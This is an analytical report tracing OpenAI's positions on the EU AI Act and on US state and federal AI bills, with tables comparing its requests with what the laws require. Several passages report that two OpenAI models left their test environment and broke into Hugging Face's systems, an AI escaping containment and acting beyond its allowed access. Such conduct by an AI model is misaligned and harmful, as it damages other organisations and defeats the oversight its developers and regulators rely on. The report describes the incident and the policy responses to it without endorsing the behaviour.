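| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default | Had no wording that made them inherently high risk, but gave "foundation models" separate duties |
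| Drop the clause on text that seems human | Did not include the clause |
| Allow safety fixes without a new assessment | No matching change reported by Perrigo |
| Exclude minor uses in hiring and education | Exempted systems that merely assist human decisions or do not materially affect them |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." The text that TIME called final was the Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council, and the Act did not enter into force until August 2024.

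These matches don't prove that OpenAI caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had also made the central argument, so nobody can tell from the text whose lobbying worked, if anyone's did. Legislators could also have seen for themselves that the clause on text that seems human-written was too broad, especially after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The Parliament also added duties that OpenAI had not requested in the white paper. Providers of foundation models would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had supported the new category and had written the white paper at the request of EU policymakers.

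Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require better evidence of influence, such as a legislator's account of why a clause was removed or an official draft that copied OpenAI's wording. The documents TIME published show what OpenAI wanted and that it had access to the officials drafting the law.

### "We'll cease operating"

On 24 May 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters at University College London that OpenAI might leave the EU. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, according to Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*. He added that there were "technical limits to what's possible". He again objected mainly to the high-risk label, which the draft might have applied to ChatGPT and GPT-4. He called the law "not inherently flawed" and said he wanted something between the traditional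 European and American approaches.

Altman also told Reuters that the draft "would be overregulating" but that he had heard "it's going to get pulled back" (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*). Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused him of attempting "blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data, transparency, safety and security, its systems "aren't fit for the European market". On 26 May, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

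The Decoder (2023) suggested that Altman had only stated the obvious, because a company that cannot comply with a law has to leave the market. It also thought OpenAI had never intended to lose more than 500 million potential customers to Google. The conditional wording of his remark supports this reading. But a conditional warning can put pressure on legislators, especially while they are revising the text, as Altman knew they were.

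The remark is better evidence of what OpenAI objected to than of whether it would have left the EU. Altman was complaining about duties on ChatGPT and GPT-4, which he had also wanted to exempt from his proposed licence.

### What the Act requires

The final Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models, and both have applied since 2 August 2025. The lower level covers every provider. As the European Commission's *Article 53* lists them, providers must:

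- keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", meaning its advanced capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses this risk, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, which says the threshold is under review.

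A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risks. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also protect the model against theft and attack and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

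The EU threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. On the assumptions that put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $139 million, 10^25 would cost about $14 million, which many more companies can afford. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above the EU threshold.

| What Altman asked of the Senate | What the Act requires for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|
| A licence to develop and release a model | No licence, but the developer must notify the Commission |
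| An agency that can withdraw the licence | The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Specific tests that a model must pass before release | The developer must test the model, but the Act sets no pass mark |
| Audits by independent experts | No routine outside audit, but the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model |
| Publication of test results | The developer gives results to the authorities on request |
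| Strong security | Adequate protection for the model and the hardware it runs on |
| A capability threshold, if possible | A compute threshold, with power to designate other models |
| No licence for models like those of 2023 | No exemption for models at the level of GPT-4 |

The Act is therefore closer to registration with compulsory testing than to licensing. Under Altman's plan, Larkfield could not have released Heron, its model with the worrying virus result, until an agency approved it. Under the Act, Larkfield would have to tell the Commission about Heron and reduce the risk, but it could release the model in June without anyone's approval unless the Commission stepped in to stop it.

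The difference is smaller once a model is on the market. Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can demand a recall, which has much the same effect as withdrawing a licence. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make any promises to reduce a systemic risk legally binding. Altman's proposed licence would have been stricter for the models it covered, but the Act covered more models, including products OpenAI was already selling.

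### Signing the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so the EU had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. They published it on 10 July 2025. OpenAI announced the next day that it intended to sign, the second leading AI company to do so after France's Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI as a signatory, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM and Microsoft, but not Meta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules in some other way.

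By signing the Code, OpenAI showed that it was willing to follow detailed rules for its current models, and it decided faster than most of its competitors. But it gave up little by signing, because the Act bound it either way and the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* said the Code reinforced safety measures the company had pioneered. If so, following the Code would add little to OpenAI's costs. OpenAI later cited its European compliance as a substitute for compliance with American state rules.

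In the same announcement, OpenAI complained that in Europe "the limelight has been taken by regulation". It wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups and smaller businesses. A company that hoped to use the Act as a barrier would have had no reason to ask for this. But many of those start-ups build products on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want their costs kept down.

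### Simpler rules and later deadlines

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had used the company's EU Economic Blueprint to call on European policymakers to "reset and rethink their current approach to regulating AI", according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*. OpenAI wanted the EU to keep rules that helped AI grow and revise those that did not. It also wanted much more investment in AI, according to heise online's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU*.

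In July 2026 the EU adopted a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected. The amendments also relaxed a duty to train staff in the use of AI and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

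OpenAI had asked for simplification in general, but no public statement from the company on the omnibus itself has surfaced. The delay is also poor evidence that OpenAI postponed its own regulation. It applied to high-risk systems, the category OpenAI had tried to keep GPT-3 out of, but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. It mainly benefited companies that sell AI for uses such as hiring, though OpenAI may gain indirectly if they buy more access to its models.

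### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the general-purpose rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It cannot enforce the rules before August 2027 against models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

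In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from "a corporate blog post", according to 高. If he was right, OpenAI failed to volunteer the kind of information that a frontier regulator most needs, which would damage its claim to want oversight more than anything in the white paper. But Benifei may not have known about any confidential contacts between OpenAI and the Commission, and it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report on models still in testing.

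The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He also said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. In November the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission is not known to have fined OpenAI or recalled any of its models.

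### Contradiction or steady preference?

The main argument for a contradiction is that Altman told the Senate he supported published test results and independent audits of existing models, whereas in Brussels OpenAI had cited its own safeguards as a reason to exempt its products from the strictest rules. Its conduct also fits Paul Barrett's prediction that AI companies would find fault with each specific bill. A senator who heard "regulate us" in May 2023 could reasonably have felt misled after reading the white paper in June.

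OpenAI's defenders can reply that since 2022 it had consistently wanted light rules for GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and strict ones only for much more capable successors. The white paper predates the hearing, so OpenAI did not begin working privately against a licence after publicly asking for one. It also had no European licence to oppose, because the Act never included one. The high-risk label would have burdened every company selling a general-purpose system, including smaller ones, so a company looking for a barrier to competition might have welcomed it.

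This defence is well documented for existing products but much weaker for future ones. No record has surfaced of OpenAI asking the EU to license frontier models, although in 2023 the EU was much closer than Congress to passing a binding law. The closest OpenAI is known to have come was supporting a separate category of foundation models. It may have had an innocent reason, since the Act was already well advanced and Altman thought the United States should lead. But experts interviewed in early 2024 said that companies had lobbied in Europe to raise the compute threshold. No published document shows that OpenAI was one of them, but if it was, it tried to weaken rules for the most capable models, which would contradict its Senate testimony.

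A consistent position can still be self-interested. A company that wanted to postpone regulation would have taken the same position as one that sincerely thought GPT-4 was safe and its successors might not be. Their positions should diverge once the successors arrive. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was selling models far more capable than GPT-4, and two of its models had broken into another company's systems. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, published on 31 July 2026, OpenAI asked for rules that were "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" but did not mention the break-in or a licence.

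## What did OpenAI do when states wrote their own bills?

In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, the strictest state bill on frontier models, and then asked for an easier way to comply with the weaker bill that followed. In 2026 it supported several state laws and a bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits. None of these bills would have created a licence.

SB 1047 would have applied only to models larger than GPT-4, going by outside estimates of GPT-4's size. That makes it a test of the best defence of OpenAI's conduct in Europe, which is that the company wanted light rules for GPT-4 and strict ones for more capable successors. OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should be left to the federal government.

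### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The final version covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that spent more than $10 million on substantial further training of such a model would have had the same duties as the original developer.

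Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol without trade secrets and other sensitive details, and show the full text to California's Attorney General on request.

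Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and other comparably serious harms. From 2026 the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, and a senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance.

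SB 1047 contained a version of the audits, standards and tests that Altman had asked the Senate for, but it did not require the licence he wanted. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical Larkfield model with the worrying virus result, used enough computing to be covered and cost $120 million to train. The bill would have prohibited Larkfield from releasing Heron if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm. Larkfield would have judged that risk itself, without needing an official to agree. It could have released Heron in June and sent in its compliance statement up to 30 days later.

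If the Attorney General thought Larkfield had judged badly, he could have sued to stop it. For a violation that hurt people, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, a court could also have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training ($12 million for Heron), or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation ($36 million). SB 1047 was therefore stricter than mandatory testing but less strict than pre-release approval.

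An earlier version of the bill came closer to the agency Altman had described. It would have set up a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certifications, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that developers would also have sent the division their full protocols and audit reports. Wiener removed the division in August 2024, after Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, asked for changes. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that a smaller Board of Frontier Models remained. The board would have had nine members, including one from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, and none could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. It would have approved updates to the bill's thresholds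 but could not have approved or rejected a model.

The same amendments replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Brookings thought the new standard was probably less rigorous but gave developers more legal certainty, because courts have applied "reasonable care" for centuries.

### Would it have kept competitors out?

SB 1047 would have made a poor entry barrier. Analysts for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called its requirements "not onerous" and noted that only a new law could change the $100 million threshold. A threshold in dollars also avoids a problem with Altman's exemption for less capable models, which could disappear as training got cheaper. On the assumptions that put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $139 million, a 30 percent fall in the price of computing would cut it to $97 million,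 and a model of that size would no longer be covered. As prices fell, small companies would have had more room to build models without being covered, but the public would have had less protection if cheap models turned out to be dangerous.

Developers of open-weight models had more to fear. The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled, so nobody would have had to recall a model from other people's computers. But developers also had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk, and anyone can modify an open-weight model. OpenAI could have met that duty more easily because its models were closed, which gave it a self-interested reason to favor this part of the bill.

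### OpenAI's letter against the bill

On 21 August 2024, six days after the amendments and a week before the final votes, OpenAI told Wiener in a letter that it opposed SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, signed the letter, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). He supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but wrote that their regulation must be "shaped and implemented at the federal level".

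Kwon argued that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security, and that federal agencies know more about them than a state does. States that hired their own experts would compete with the federal government for the few available. He also said that different state rules would slow American companies in their race with China, and that strict rules in California might drive engineers and entrepreneurs away. He thought states should deal with matters such as biased hiring software, deepfakes, and the building of data centres and power plants.

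Federal agencies have classified knowledge of weapons that a state attorney general lacks, and this would matter in a lawsuit over whether a company had tested properly for biological risks. But SB 1047 relied on federal expertise more than Kwon's letter suggests. It told developers to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute. It did not apply where its duties would strictly conflict with a federal contract, or "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The preemption clause added little, since a valid federal law overrides a state law anyway, but it confirms that SB 1047 could not have blocked a federal licence.

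The bill would not have needed many state experts either, because developers would have run the tests and private auditors would have checked their compliance. State officials would have set thresholds, written rules for auditors and gone to court. To avoid the bill, a company would have had to give up its customers in California. Moving its headquarters to Texas would not have been enough, because the definition of a developer did not depend on location.

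The larger weakness of the federal argument is that OpenAI offered no comparable federal rule. Kwon listed three bills in Congress that the company supported. One would have backed the AI Safety Institute, another would have given researchers access to computing, and the third would have paid for AI education. None would have let the government stop a dangerous model. He did not mention licensing, the federal rule OpenAI's chief executive had requested fifteen months earlier. If OpenAI had objected only to states making the rules, it would have had good reason to bring up licensing.

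### Wiener and two former employees reply

Wiener answered the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), remarking that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. That is slightly unfair, because Kwon had objected to enforcement by the Attorney General and to the Board of Frontier Models. But he did not claim that any of the safety duties was unworkable, and he proposed no amendments. Wiener also cited support from national security figures, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, so at least some people with the expertise Kwon had in mind did not think the subject was off limits to a state.

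On 22 August two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. They had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI responsibly. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they cited Altman's Senate testimony and wrote that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They noted that Congress showed no willingness to act and could override California if it ever did. They compared the warning about companies leaving the state to OpenAI's earlier warning about leaving Europe.

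Saunders and Kokotajlo's best point was that OpenAI had already promised to do most of what SB 1047 required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. If so, the bill would have required little new safety work from OpenAI but added a penalty for breaking its promises. Saunders and Kokotajlo were not neutral, but anyone can check this claim by comparing the documents. Their charge of hypocrisy is somewhat weaker, since Altman had asked for a federal agency and had never promised to support every state bill.

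Anthropic responded differently to the same bill, SB 1047. It asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms to the industry, Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic had therefore helped to weaken the bill before giving it lukewarm support. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but quoted its view that the bill imposed "a feasible compliance burden". Kwon wrote that OpenAI was joining other AI labs in opposing the bill, but Anthropic, which was in much the same business and had less money, thought it could comply.

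### A veto for other reasons

The bill passed its final state Senate vote 29 to 9, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for something risky.

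Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's risks to national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. OpenAI got the outcome it wanted, but nothing in the governor's stated reasons shows that its letter persuaded him. He may have left out the reasons that mattered most to him, though, and he did mention the danger of holding back innovation.

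His criticism also applies to Altman's plan, because the licence Altman proposed would have ignored how people used a model. A capability threshold, which Altman preferred, would have addressed the objection about small but dangerous models if anyone had found a way to write one.

### California tries again with SB 53

Newsom appointed a group of experts to suggest a better approach, and Wiener turned their advice into SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". Its main duties apply to developers that use a very large amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release. Developers that meet only the computing threshold have lighter duties. SB 53, officially the California Legislature's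 *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 also requires developers to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It is essentially a disclosure rule that does not require outside audits, forbid a dangerous release or give anyone the power to approve a model.

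Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom in August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules once it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, both of which OpenAI had done. He also wanted the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that large companies could bear more easily.

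Avoiding duplicate paperwork is a reasonable aim, and the request for an exemption counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted a barrier. But Lehane was asking for a lot, because the federal agreements he mentioned were voluntary. A developer could have replaced a compulsory state duty with a promise to let the government test its models. He had suggested a similar exchange that March, in which companies that voluntarily let a federal institute review their models might receive protection from state rules, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

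Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the state's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law, rule or guidance document in place of SB 53, if the federal standard is similar or stricter and the developer can show that it complies. This provision grants part of what OpenAI had requested, but on stricter terms, because signing up to a standard isn't enough. It also does not cover the EU Code.

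People now describe OpenAI's position on SB 53 in opposite ways. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls SB 53 a law that the company "once fought", while Lehane wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI "has supported" it. Lehane's letter of August 2025 fits neither description well. In it, he asked Newsom for a way around the bill's requirements, without naming SB 53 or asking him to sign or veto it. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, according to a TechCrunch report of 8 September 2025 cited in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

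### The subpoenas

Before Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53. In the subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, OpenAI sought "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. OpenAI also subpoenaed other nonprofits that had criticised its plans to change its corporate structure. Calvin accused the company of using a lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

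Kwon publicly gave OpenAI's explanation in October 2025. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its restructuring, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his side. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who funded Encode and whether it was working with a competitor. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments on aligning it with other standards.

That explains why OpenAI asked about money and about Musk, who owned a rival AI company, but it explains much less well why OpenAI wanted every document about a state safety bill. Lawyers often ask for more than they need, and OpenAI may have suspected that Musk was also behind Encode's work on the bill. But Encode had only a handful of staff, and the demand for documents about SB 53 arrived while the bill was still pending. Whatever OpenAI intended, the demand would have made it more expensive to campaign for the bill. The demand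 is stronger evidence against OpenAI than its letter to Newsom is, because a company that only wants consistent rules does not need its opponents' files.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53 and signed it in December. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the final law, like SB 53, as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

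When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of it and also asked for a federal law. By then the bill no longer included its ban on dangerous releases. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, writes that OpenAI "successfully influenced" the California and New York laws, but does not say which provisions the company changed. Other technology companies had also lobbied in New York, and Hochul had her own reasons to want the two states' rules to match.

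### An Illinois shield against lawsuits

OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony than anything it did in New York. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms that its frontier model caused if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations or for more than $100 million, according to The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*.

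The word "recklessly" matters because recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, while ordinary negligence means failing to take reasonable care. If Larkfield carelessly skipped a standard test and Heron then helped someone start an epidemic, the victims' families could normally sue for negligence, but under SB 3444 they would lose as long as Larkfield had posted the required documents on its website.

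In June 2023 Altman warned the Senate against very loose liability. SB 3444 would have loosened liability for the same disasters he had given as the reason for a licence. It also would not have required anything like a licence in return, since no official would have had to review the protocol or find it adequate. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil told Fortune (2026) that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

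OpenAI said it supported the bill because it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. A spokesperson also pointed to the company's work with lawmakers in California and New York on safety rules and penalties. There is a respectable argument for limiting liability, since a single enormous judgment could bankrupt a developer, and fear of one might keep useful products off the market. But SB 3444 lacked the outside certification that Ball's scheme would require in return for such protection.

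SB 3444 also repeated the idea in OpenAI's letter to Newsom. A developer would count as complying if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The match suggests that OpenAI's proposal had reached Cunningham, though it does not prove that the company drafted his bill. BillTrack50 notes that the act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

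The shield would have protected only the developers of models above the thresholds, so the maker of a cheaper model that caused the same disaster would have remained liable for negligence. Critics of the 2023 licence might have expected this advantage for large developers. But cheaper models were less likely to cause such a disaster, and the advantage was probably small compared with the shield's main effect, which was to move the cost of an accident from every frontier developer to the victims.

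The bill did not become law that spring. On 22 May 2026 the Illinois Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, as usually happens when a bill misses a deadline.

### Audits and "reverse federalism"

That same month, OpenAI endorsed a stricter Illinois bill. SB 315 requires the kind of disclosure that California and New York do, plus a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), he complained that Congress and the president had not passed anything similar because many of them were "captive to special interests".

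Altman had asked for independent audits in 2023, and this was the first binding American law on frontier models that both required them and had OpenAI's support. Calvin, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, said he was pleasantly surprised, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026). His reaction carries some weight because he had little reason to flatter the company. OpenAI endorsed the law before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, so embarrassment over that incident can't explain its support.

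Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws that together work as a national standard until Congress adopts one. His *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) lists what he wanted in each law: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned states against "mission creep", meaning managing major national security risks or carrying out highly technical reviews.

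Two years earlier, Kwon had wanted states to leave frontier models alone. OpenAI had now given up that position, though it still wanted the federal government to do the testing. OpenAI said it changed because Congress had not acted. That is plausible, but Saunders and Kokotajlo had made the same point about Congress in 2024, when OpenAI was using the prospect of federal action to argue against SB 1047. The content of the bills had also changed. None of the state laws on frontier models that OpenAI supported included SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases. Politico reported that the laws Lehane favoured were generally more permissive than AI safety advocates wanted, and would give OpenAI a stable set of rules.

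OpenAI also added staff for this work. In September 2026 it hired Jessica Schumer, a former Amazon policy executive and the daughter of Senator Chuck Schumer, to run policy in the Northeast, Curi reported. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for Meta, took over policy in the Southeast, and Thomas MacLellan took over state cyber defence policy.

### Asking California for more

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The break-in at Hugging Face had not triggered the law's reporting duty, as Constantin explains, and OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily. The company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. According to *OpenAI Report Card*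 (2026), a website run by critics of the company, OpenAI also called for shutdown controls and independent audits in its letter to Newsom.

SB 1047 had required both. Its definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and developers would have had to report incidents within 72 hours, even for models not on the market. If Newsom had signed it, OpenAI might have had to report the break-in to the Attorney General. The definition also required that an incident "demonstrably" raise the risk of a critical harm, and lawyers could have disputed whether this one did. Still, in 2026 OpenAI was asking for protections much like those in SB 1047, which it had helped to oppose in 2024.

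An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might be partly about preventing a catastrophe and partly about hindering competitors. The second motive is possible, since OpenAI was already introducing such monitoring after the break-in, so complying would have cost it less than it cost competitors who hadn't started. But SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Unless California lowered that threshold, the new rules would mostly burden companies that could easily afford them.

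OpenAI endorsed four more California bills in Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), published on 9 September. SB 813 would set up a process for the state to recognise independent organisations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. SB 1119 would protect children who use companion chatbots. AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, which could stop someone from growing a virus even if a model had explained how. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could influence only whether Newsom signed them. Lehane also reported that OpenAI supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill.

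| Bill | Main requirements | Whom it covered | Anything like a licence? | OpenAI's position and stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, tests, audits, incident reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | No, but it banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk | Opposed it in August 2024, because frontier rules should be federal | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
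| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | No | Asked in August 2025 to comply through EU or federal arrangements, to avoid duplication; asked for a stronger law in August 2026 | Law since September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports | Large frontier developers | Not in the final law; the legislature's version banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk | Supported the final law, as a step towards a national standard | Law since December 2025 |
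| Illinois SB 3444 | Published protocol and report, in return for protection from lawsuits | Developers of models above 10^26 operations or $100 million | No | Supported it in 2026, to reduce risk while keeping the technology available | Returned to committee in May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure, incident reports, yearly independent audits | Frontier developers | No | Supported it in May 2026, as part of "reverse federalism" | Law since July 2026 |
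| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Recognition of risk assessors, standards for auditors | Assessors and auditors | Not for AI models | Supported both in September 2026, to build a system of independent assessment | Passed the legislature in 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Age checks, audits and parental controls | Companion chatbots that children use | No | Supported it in August 2026, to protect young people | Passed the legislature in 2026 |
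| California AB 1864 | Screening of DNA orders | Makers of synthetic DNA and of the equipment | No | Supported it in September 2026, to guard against biological threats | Passed the legislature in 2026 |

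## Why did OpenAI come to oppose approval before release?

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary scheme instead of the licence it had once requested. Two months later, Altman told the Senate that a government approval process would be "disastrous". The only reason he gave for changing his mind was a growing fear that regulation would go too far. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to dislike delay, and the government was hostile to licensing. In June 2026, the same government began to control releases, and OpenAI complied under protest.

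OpenAI seems to have stopped calling for licensing before it began to oppose it. Altman and OpenAI asked for licensing in the summer of 2023, but Kwon's August 2024 letter against SB 1047 called for federal rules without mentioning licensing.

### Protection from state laws in return for cooperation

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its advice on the AI Action Plan that President Trump had ordered. In it, Lehane (2025) proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between the government and AI companies. The Commerce Department would oversee it, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined could test their models on secure government premises. In return they would get classified warnings about threats and an easier route to federal contracts.

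They would also get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane cited SB 1047 as an example. He counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that China would benefit if American companies had to obey them, because states could not easily enforce them against Chinese developers. That is a fair point, but it applies to almost any American law, including the federal licence Altman had wanted.

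Lehane's plan for regulation contained no licence, no compulsory tests and no power to block a release. If Larkfield had joined, a state with a law like SB 1047 could not have sued to stop the release of Heron either. The best argument for this exchange is that protection from such lawsuits would have given reluctant companies a reason to show their models to the government, which a purely voluntary scheme would not have done.

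The plan is poor evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out, because Lehane wanted start-ups to be able to join and asked for a "sandbox" to help them. It fits better with the accusation that OpenAI wanted to delay regulation, since it would have removed binding state rules without replacing them with binding federal ones. Fortune (2025) contrasted the plan with the many times Altman had "begged for AI regulation".

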